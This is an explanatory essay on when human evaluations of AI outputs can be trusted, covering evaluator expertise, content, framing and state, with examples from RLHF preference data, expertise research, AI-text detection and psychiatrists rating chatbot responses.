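# When Human Evaluations Are Reliable: Evaluator, Content and State

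## What it means for a human evaluation to be reliable

In human evaluation of artificial intelligence, people judge what an AI system produces. They may judge whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether code is safe to run. Developers use these judgments to train AI systems, compare them and decide whether to release them. The people judging are called evaluators, raters, annotators or judges. Evaluators are right far more often in some circumstances than in others, and four factors may explain the difference: the evaluator's expertise, the content being judged, the framing of the question, and the evaluator's state, such as fatigue or haste.

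Judgments of this kind affect models most directly in preference training, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that evaluators, or a model of those evaluators, rate highly. This is usually done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Evaluators compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the language model to maximize the predicted reward. Once the reward model is used for scoring, no person looks at most of the language model's outputs, so a consistent mistake in the evaluators' judgments can pass into the reward model and then into the finished product.

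Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their models, also rely on human judgment. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but a person usually wrote the answer key, and essays or medical advice need a human reader. In an audit, people check a system's behaviour for signs of danger, before its release or during use. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) describe human judgments as critical at every stage of alignment training (meant to make AI systems behave as people want), from curating data to overseeing systems as they carry out tasks. They add that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgments.

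### Accuracy, consistency and error

The ground truth is the answer used to decide whether a judgment is right or wrong, and accuracy is the share of judgments that match it. Consistency is agreement, either between evaluators who judge the same item or between one evaluator's judgments of it at different times. Psychologists call consistency "reliability", which can be confusing because consistent judgments can all be wrong.

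Evaluators can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then asks what the ball costs. The chatbot answers ten cents. Twenty evaluators glance at the answer, find it obvious and mark it correct, and a month later they all do so again. But the ball costs five cents. If it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

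The twenty evaluators made a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction across judgments. Random error, such as a slip of the finger or a misread word, varies from one judgment to the next. Pooling independent judgments reduces random error because the slips cancel out, but it does not remove systematic error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists several systematic errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and evaluators can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. Length and fluency are surface features, properties of an output that sway judgment but don't determine whether it is correct.

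Whether an error counts as random depends on which judgments one pools. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws of reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in training data. An idiosyncratic belief is systematic within one person's judgments. If an evaluator marks down every list because he dislikes bullet points, asking him a hundred times will not help, but asking a hundred people with different dislikes will. If a whole culture shares a blind spot, neither method will correct it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in evaluators' state during the work systematically distort their labels. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members'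 labels may all shift in the same direction, and pooling them would not correct the error.

Evaluators can disagree without any of them making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in language processing that traces much disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one evaluator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may answer completely consistently and report a real preference, but two of them are still measuring something other than what the developer had in mind, and repeating the question will never reveal that.

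Evaluators are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A person who guesses at yes-or-no questions and reports 50% confidence every time is calibrated, but their answers are useless. When evaluators are well calibrated, developers can use their stated confidence to decide which judgments to rely on. AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident judgments and less to poorly calibrated evaluators.

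### Reliability as a probability

With these terms in hand, reliability has a compact definition:

reliability = P(the judgment is correct | evaluator, content, framing, state)

The vertical bar means "given". A single verdict is either right or wrong, so the probability belongs to a class of verdicts. One class might be practising cardiologists' verdicts, made in their first hour of work, on whether short answers about heart drugs state the correct dose. If 95 in 100 of those verdicts are right, the reliability of the class is about 95%. A judgment is reliable if it comes from a class that is accurate often enough for how the judgment will be used. Eighty per cent may be enough to rank two chatbots over thousands of comparisons, if the errors are random, but it would not be enough to certify that a system never gives out a fatal dose.

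A reliability condition is a feature that predicts how accurate an evaluation is and that one can observe without knowing the right answer. It can be a feature of the evaluator, the content, the framing or the state.

Suppose an evaluator judges items with two possible answers. She is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items. Something misleads her on the remaining fifth, and she is right only 40% of the time there. Her overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Now suppose several evaluators like her vote independently and the majority decides the answer.

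| Evaluators voting | Majority right on the four-fifths | Majority right on the misleading fifth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 15.4% | 83.1% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Five voters do better than one because, on most items, the majority outvotes the occasional mistake. On the misleading fifth of items, each evaluator leans towards the wrong answer, so a larger panel is more likely to choose it. Beyond five voters, the losses on these items outweigh the gains on the rest. A very large panel is only as accurate as a single person, and it gets every misleading item wrong, though never by a nearly unanimous vote. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) draw the general lesson from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century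 result about voting, that majorities can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones and make weakly bad judgments worse.

A developer who knew only the 80% figure would misjudge this badly, because the average combines two classes of items with different reliability. If the evaluator were right 80% of the time on every item, a panel of five would be right 94.2% of the time, and a large panel would be right almost every time. If some observable feature identified the misleading fifth, the developer could send those items elsewhere and keep the panel of five for the rest, where it is right 99.1% of the time.

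Real evaluations don't divide so neatly, but Ghafouri and colleagues describe when pooling should work. Evaluators must share an understanding of what they are judging and hold views that persist over time and across contexts, and the interface must capture those views without distorting them. Disagreement is then mostly random error. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these requirements, but that judgments of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support often don't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy", as opposed to "crisp", and holds that human judgment of fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed.

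### What counts as the right answer

Every figure for accuracy depends on a ground truth, and researchers have several ways of getting one. None is good for all purposes.

The simplest way to test whether an evaluation is reliable is to use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the evaluator does not. These questions must be hard enough that a false answer looks plausible and easy enough that the true one is beyond dispute, and Irving and Askell note that these requirements conflict. A larger problem is that developers most want human judgment where no other source of truth exists. If they had one, they would train the model on it directly. Accuracy on questions with known answers is therefore evidence of accuracy on the others only if the skill transfers, and expertise often fails to transfer between domains.

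Researchers can also plant an error and see who finds it. Irving and Askell built a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the evaluator can't see. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They argue by drawing rectangles on the hidden picture, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only move that can't be a lie. In informal play the honest player won most of the time. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because an evaluator could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is much easier for an honest person than for a human liar. Planted errors are also limited by the abilities of the people who plant them. Training pressure may lead a model to errors that no experimenter would think of, and people who catch planted errors may miss those.

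Later outcomes provide a ready-made standard for checking evaluations. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked people to forecast world events and scored them once the outcomes were known. Some amateurs beat both their peers and many professional forecasters, and stayed accurate over years. But outcomes arrive slowly, and much of the difficulty in the forecasting research lay in assembling enough good questions. Outcomes also show only what followed from the decision that was made. If an auditor approves a system and nothing goes wrong after its release, he may have judged well or been lucky. If he rejects a system, what would have happened after its release remains unknown.

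For questions in science or law, experimenters often fall back on what experts agree on. Irving and Askell call this "only approximate truth", though good enough for informative experiments. Agreement among experts is still a form of consistency, and as with the bat and the ball, people can consistently give the wrong answer. Experts who learned the same mistake from the same textbooks will agree on it. A panel of experts also doesn't help with a question that demands deeper knowledge than any person has.

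Under the most ambitious standard, the right answer is the one an evaluator would give after ideal reflection, with all relevant knowledge, help in avoiding her biases, and as much time to think as she likes. Philosophers call the state in which such reflection settles reflective equilibrium. This standard covers questions of value, which the other standards mostly leave out, and it explains how a person can be wrong about what she herself wants.

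Nobody can carry out the procedure, however, and Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for actual people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, so removing the errors may not leave a definite set of answers. They expect people and cultures to disagree even at the end of reflection. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise denies that human values define a single, fixed target. It distinguishes three problems: choosing a target, finding out what people want, and dealing with changes in the target over time. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about alignment but not as a final standard, since they can be inconsistent, misinformed, sensitive to framing or adapted to oppressive conditions.

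An evaluator may also have no preference for reflection to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave seemingly random replies. They had no opinion but answered anyway, and a verdict given that way carries no information about preferences. Some preferences form only when the question is asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. These can still carry information. An evaluator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it.

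Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors in no particular direction should have left the average roughly unchanged, so the inconsistency seems to be partly systematic. Determining which of the two verdicts was correct would require a ground truth about harm, which consistency cannot provide.

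A partial standard is sometimes enough to show that some judgments are wrong. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements and randomly assigned them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names significantly changed the rate of replies. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people accept that the decision should not depend on the name, and by that standard some of the judgments were wrong.

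AISI's agenda on systematic human error handles the difficulty by assuming that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if no one can discern it at the time, for instance because its consequences will be unambiguously good or bad. This assumption is easy to grant for code, medicine and arithmetic. It may be false for contested questions of value, where "accuracy" needs either a stated standard of reflection or a narrower question, such as whether an output breaks a given rule.

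### Why direct answers go wrong

Irving and Askell consider a plan to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and train a model on the answers. They give four reasons why the answers may be wrong.

People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group, and they tend to answer direct questions with a fast, heuristic reaction when slower deliberation would have been better. They may also lack knowledge of the domain. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law, and some questions require more specialisms than any one person has. People also have limited cognitive capacity, so they can fail to answer a question even when they have every relevant fact, as when evaluating a chess position or designing the best transit system for a city.

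The remaining reason is that correctness may be local. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right amount to return may be at least half in one community and something else in another. A researcher could find out by asking earlier participants how much the trustee *should* return, which is a different question from how much most trustees *do* return. Local correctness differs from bias, ignorance and limited capacity, which keep evaluators from an answer that exists independently of them. Here the answer itself depends on the community, so even a careful and well-informed outsider can get it wrong.

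In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. (P contains the problems a computer can solve efficiently without making random choices, and BPP contains those it can solve efficiently with them.) One debater was lying, and the layperson picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. A single trial can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that lack of knowledge can spoil a judgment before the evaluator has weighed any argument, by leading them to misunderstand the question.

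Voudouris and colleagues describe five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by expertise. Three of these overlap with the earlier list. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples of bias: irrelevant alternatives that shift a choice between two options, anchors that skew numerical estimates, and satisficing, which means choosing the first option that seems good enough.

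Attention and throughput become bottlenecks when there is a lot to evaluate. An evaluator who could correctly judge any one log of an AI agent's actions may still fail at the five-hundredth, and AI systems produce ever more behaviour to monitor. Counterfactual reasoning matters because judging an action often means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, which the evaluator never observes. These bottlenecks relate to different terms in the definition of reliability. Expertise belongs to the evaluator, attention belongs to the evaluator's state, and context can enter through the framing. Plural values belong to the content, so improving the evaluators will not remove them.

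### Stating a condition without the answer

A reliability condition has to pick out good judgments in advance, so a list of things that go wrong is not enough. Moral philosophers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed to extract reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest from the judgments of people who judge well. He therefore needed to say who those people are and which of their judgments to use.

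Rawls set four conditions for a competent judge. The judge must have at least normal intelligence. He must know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, along with the particular facts of the case. He must be reasonable, meaning that he follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, reconsiders his opinions and tries to allow for his own prejudices. And he must have a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, so that he can weigh each as if it were his own.

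Separate conditions apply to the judgment, since a competent person can judge badly on a bad day or under threat. The judge must be safe from the consequences of his verdict and must not stand to gain from it, because fear and partiality obstruct justice. The case must be a real conflict, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult, so that he has had the chance to think about such matters. He must have looked into the facts and heard all sides. He must feel certain of the verdict. It must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. Finally, it must be intuitive in Rawls's sense, meaning that the judge does not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle, though he may think for a long time.

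None of these conditions requires a verdict to be correct. Rawls wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable because competent judges seem to follow it, and the argument would have been circular if he had defined a competent judge as someone who accepts the principle. Requiring judgments to be intuitive prevents the same circularity, since a verdict derived from a principle cannot test that principle. Likewise, in AI evaluation, evaluators who apply a company's written rubric can show whether an output satisfies the rubric, but their verdicts are not evidence that the rubric is a good one.

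If a developer defines good evaluators as those who agree with the majority and drops the rest, measured agreement will rise whether or not the majority is right. In the voting example, about 60% of a large panel gets each misleading item wrong, so the rule would drop the 40% who were right.

Right answers are still useful for testing a proposed condition for reliability. A developer might propose that evaluators with nursing experience judge medical answers well, then test this on questions with known answers. Applying the condition does not depend on knowing the right answers, and the test uses different questions from those the evaluators will later judge alone. Irving and Askell look for filters like this to select good evaluators. Ideally, using the filter requires no independent source of truth, though experimenters need one to find out whether it works.

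R. M. Hare accused Rawls of intuitionism and subjectivism, and Peter Singer accused him of subjectivism and relativism. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls's method against both critics. O'Neil argues that Rawls relies only on judgments on which competent judges have reached a consensus, and that an appeal to moral consensus is unavoidable at some point. That may be enough in ethics, if no further standard is available, but it is a poor defence for factual judgments, because a consensus about facts can be false.

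Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome was more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed. The "Outline" shows one way this could happen. Rawls requires a competent judge to use the criteria of inductive logic, and one of the principles he then proposes admits only beliefs supported by inductive evidence as grounds for overriding another person's claim. He uses this principle to condemn the Inquisition. The conclusion is hard to dispute, but his description of the judge already contained part of it. Similarly, a developer who hires only university graduates as evaluators may select for an opinion that graduates tend to share, even without naming a favoured answer.

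Rawls thought that judgments made under his conditions were the most likely to be right but could still be wrong. He expected people to give up some of these judgments after finding that they conflicted with a well-supported principle. In his example, competent people often condemn someone for a trait he could not have changed even if he had wanted to. When somebody points out the rule against doing so, they frequently decide that their own judgment was wrong.

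## Expertise: which evaluators judge accurately

Credentials, years of experience, intelligence and confidence are the easiest signs of expertise to observe, but an evaluator can have all four and still judge badly. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler tie expertise to performance: an expert can repeatedly do better than other people. Some researchers instead ask members of a profession to name its experts, which risks measuring reputation rather than performance.

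Experience does not always improve judgment. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that many accounting tasks are unlikely to teach accountants what they need for expert performance. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated, experienced specialists made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They also describe a 1969 study in which statisticians and methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic experiments badly because they followed their intuitions and ignored rules they knew. Intelligence does not guarantee accuracy either. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard who tried the bat-and-ball question gave the wrong answer, ten cents.

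Evaluators can be confident without being accurate. Confidence is still the most tempting sign of accuracy, because anyone can ask for it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

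### Where skilled intuition comes from

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions worked. They spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

Their argument starts from Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Chess masters may recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them see a good move without calculating every possibility. Fire commanders usually thought of only one plan. They imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

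If intuition is recognition, it can be accurate only where valid cues exist, meaning cues with a stable relationship to whatever the person is judging. A burning building probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses. A share price is different, because if public information predicted its rise, traders would already have bought the share and raised the price. Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. Good poker players still lose hands, but their skill improves their bets. People can also use cues they can't name. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that infants were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

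The person must also have learned the cues, which takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

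People without skill also have intuitions, and these feel no different from skilled ones. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so weak, redundant evidence can make a person very sure. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to estimate the accuracy of an intuitive judgment is to ask whether the environment provides valid cues and whether the person has had the chance to learn them.

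The argument applies to intuition. Evaluators depend much more on valid cues and feedback when they read an answer and form an impression of it than when they follow a procedure, such as running a program, looking up a citation or checking a proof line by line. If the procedure is sound, an evaluator can be right with little practice.

Experts can also make poor use of the information they have. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because they applied the clinicians' rules consistently. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found formulas clearly better than professionals in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute this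 to the weak cues in such tasks, which people have trouble detecting and using consistently. They do not take it as evidence that clinicians are incompetent.

### Skill belongs to tasks

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why some researchers found that experts performed impressively and others found that they performed poorly. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists. His review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He then looked for task features that distinguished the two groups.

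| Experts tend to perform well when | Experts tend to perform poorly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It changes as they judge it |
| They make decisions about things | They make decisions about behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
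| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it down |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Some of these features may be results of expertise as well as causes. Competent practitioners will develop decision aids and come to agree on what they see. The list is therefore more useful for predicting where competent experts exist than for explaining how they became competent.

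Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists of occupations because they were good at some of their activities and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. An auditor may be skilled at judging accounts receivable but much less skilled at judging signs of fraud. Neither professionals nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends, so a professional may carry confidence from a task he has mastered to one he hasn't.

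Experts' advantage over novices also depends on the problem. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that this advantage should be greatest when a problem is moderately structured and smallest when it has very little structure or a great deal. In an experiment with a moderately ill-structured problem, experts used less information than novices but chose more informative pieces, and their judgments were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another.

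### Evaluators who find out they were wrong

An evaluator in preference training doesn't find out whether the reply she chose was correct, so even after ten thousand comparisons she may have learned nothing about her accuracy. If her employer scores her on agreement with her colleagues, she does get feedback, but she learns to predict their choices, including the mistakes they share.

Other evaluators get only some of the feedback they need. A programmer who runs an AI's code learns within minutes if it crashes, but may never learn that it has a security hole. A doctor has seen how her own patients fared, but she doesn't find out what readers did with the chatbot advice she rates. We can't tell from her medical degree whether her skill in diagnosis transfers to rating that advice.

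Some claims about experts therefore look too broad. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) cite Kahneman and Klein and suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably meet the conditions for skilled intuition. They write for Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluation systems from experts' judgments and so has a commercial interest in the question. Some tasks in those fields may meet the conditions, but intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers were among Shanteau's poor performers, so a developer would need evidence about the particular task.

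Machine translation provided an early comparison between professionals and other evaluators. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) compared scores from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, with those from professional translators, who marked the individual errors in Chinese–English and English–German translations from a 2020 evaluation campaign. The two sets of scores correlated weakly and ranked the translation systems quite differently, and many automatic metrics already outperformed the crowd workers.

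Even professionals rated human translations much higher than machine translations only when they marked errors one by one, not when they used simpler scoring methods. Freitag and colleagues also used the professionals' marks as the standard for everyone else, so the study can't show independently that the professionals were right. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of professionals was only 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, though it was even lower with other methods. Translators probably get more useful feedback than crowd workers, since editors and clients can send back bad work, but Freitag and colleagues didn't measure that.

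A newer experiment has a firm ground truth because the experimenters knew where each text came from. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, showed evaluators 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half to match the human articles' titles and subtitles. Evaluators labelled each article as human or AI, gave their confidence and explained their decision.

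Russell and colleagues began with five people of varied backgrounds. Four of them did not use language models for writing and performed at about the level of chance, catching 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeling about 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, and they did about as well. On the first batch, these five frequent users of language models caught an average of 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

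The evaluators got no feedback on their answers during the study, so the frequent users must have already had the skill. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day knows where the drafts came from, so each one serves as a labelled example. There were also valid cues to learn, since the AI models overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", while human writers made more grammatical errors and were willing to repeat "says". People without this practice took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, yet they were nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.03 against 4.39 on a five-point scale.

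The groups were very small, and people who edit or write for a living may read more closely than others. But Russell and colleagues predicted that four new people would do well because they frequently used AI for writing, and all four did. This habit is therefore a plausible condition for reliability on this task. The result doesn't show that these people can tell whether an article is true.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested a task on which training evaluators did not help. Evaluators read a harmful request and the reasoning an AI model wrote before answering, then predicted whether its final answer would be safe, such as a refusal, or unsafe. One group first received 100 correctly labeled examples, while the other received only instructions. The trained group's accuracy was 0.76, and the untrained group's was 0.78.

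The study is too small to establish Chan and colleagues' suggestion that training made evaluators worse. Its seven evaluators were all graduate students in computer science, and one of the groups had at most three people. They judged 60 test items, so a difference of 0.02 in accuracy is about one item, and accuracy within each group varied by 0.07 or 0.08. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because up to 75% of the examples in the study's datasets were unsafe. On a test set that was 75% unsafe, someone who always answered "unsafe" would have an accuracy of 0.75.

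The training was not much like practice with feedback. Evaluators were given a set of answered examples to read, but they didn't make their own guesses and have them corrected. One estimated that studying the examples properly would take at least 12 hours, and another didn't refer back to them. There were also few valid cues to learn. A model could write that a request was illegal and then fulfil it, and interviews suggested that evaluators had come to rely on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. The trained evaluators also agreed with one another less than the untrained ones did, perhaps because each had learned a different false cue, though groups this small could differ by chance.

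A simple statistical classifier trained on the same 100 examples predicted the outcome better than the evaluators did. It used the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome that people reading the text couldn't access. An evaluator may learn nothing even in a predictable environment if she can't see the useful cues.

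### When experts disagree

Qualified evaluators may disagree even after preparing together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 responses each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and practising on other examples. They then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

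Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses:

intraclass correlation = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between evaluators + remaining variance)

The correlation is 1 if evaluators agree exactly on each response's score and the scores differ between responses. It is about 0 if the scores carry no information about which response is better. Differences in strictness lower the correlation even when evaluators rank the responses identically. For example, if one evaluator always scores exactly a point below another and the variance between responses is 0.5, the variance between the evaluators is also 0.5, and the correlation is only 0.5.

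For the psychiatrists, the correlations ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response conveyed the AI's limitations, to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised these two values to 0.223 and 0.556. The low values may partly reflect how similar the responses were, since small disagreements can hide small differences in quality. The psychiatrists' scores for a response typically deviated by only about half a point.

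Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, not by mistake. In interviews, one gave priority to whether a response could hurt someone, another to whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third to cultural context. The scores for boundaries fit this account best. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Carelessness wouldn't produce such a regular pattern. But the two may have disagreed partly about what the scale measured, which clearer instructions could have settled.

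Other parts of the case are weaker. Jafari and colleagues note that when the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the strict one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But the strict one gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so the 96% figure adds very little. They also cite a negative value of Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, and infer that some psychiatrists scored low when others scored high. A fixed difference in strictness alone can produce a negative value. If three evaluators gave every response a 2, a 3 and a 4 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no evaluator's scores varied between responses.

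Jafari and colleagues also treat the harm scales inconsistently. They describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but they interpret the strictest psychiatrist's high harm scores, which averaged above 4.7, as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more danger. They count this as evidence of a coherent outlook. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrist found the responses unusually safe.

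The interviews took place after the psychiatrists had finished rating. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people often can't explain accurately why they made a decision, so some of the stated principles may be rationalizations. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement came from stable differences in standards and how much would have disappeared on another day.

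Even a sincere, stable principle can be mistaken. One psychiatrist worried that a cold but technically safe reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. That is partly a claim about behavior, which evidence could support or refute. Whether an AI must always disclose that it isn't a professional is more a question of values. The study gives evidence that evaluators held different standards on boundaries, but it doesn't show that their disagreement on all eight factors was free of error.

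Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain how capable clinicians could disagree so much. A psychiatrist who rates a single reply never learns what the person did next, and the people in Jafari and colleagues' study were invented. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were barely better than chance. The psychiatrists in their study disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about responses that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.461 points. Professionals who don't receive clear corrections can each develop a consistent outlook without coming to agree with one another.

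Experts can agree much more closely when they follow detailed written standards. Goldfarb and colleagues had pairs of experts classify the sources that AI models cited in answers about the news, and judge whether the answers were politically neutral. On test items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.72 for neutrality, while the highest value for any of the psychiatrists' factors was 0.209. But deciding whether a source is scholarly or journalistic is a much narrower task than judging empathy. Forum AI also revised its standards when experts disagreed, so the experts agreed partly because the standards had become easy to apply.

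### Choosing an expert without being one

A developer who knows no medicine can't tell from a doctor's answers whether the doctor is good. He may hire a fluent fraud, or hire a competent doctor and misunderstand her. He may also never notice the mistake, in which case he can't correct it by trial and error. If picking an expert requires expertise, advising people to use experts won't help those who need experts most.

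A track record avoids part of this difficulty, because counting successes takes less knowledge than achieving them. People who can't play chess can still read a player's rating. But a good record can come from luck, especially when there are many candidates. If 1,000 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right and about ten more will get nine. A developer who hired those eleven for their excellent records would be hiring people with no skill at predicting tosses. Kahneman and Klein note that people who succeed by chance in unpredictable environments tend to believe in their own skill, so they may be persuasive in an interview.

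Few professions keep records as clear as chess ratings. Klein's field of research usually relies on colleagues' opinions to identify experts, as when firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. This is reasonable if colleagues can see and compare the results, but much less useful in fields where nobody sees them, because reputations can grow without any connection to accuracy.

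Developers can also give candidates a test with known answers, but a short test doesn't reliably separate good evaluators from mediocre ones. Suppose good evaluators are right 90% of the time and mediocre ones 75%. On a test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 17, about 87% of the good evaluators pass, but so do about 23% of the mediocre ones. On a test of 100 questions with a pass mark of 84, about 98% of the good evaluators pass and only about 2% of the mediocre ones. The questions must resemble the judgments the evaluators will make, because people can be expert at some tasks in a field and not at others. An exam in medicine, for example, tests a different skill from spotting bad advice in a chatbot's reply.

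A developer with some knowledge of a subject can write the answer key for a test of people who know more, because people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have found. Few people can think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but almost everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Kahneman and Klein observe that weaker grandmasters could see that Bobby Fischer's ideas were right once someone led them through the moves. This doesn't work for questions on which nobody can verify the answer even afterwards, and the psychiatrists' ratings come close to that.

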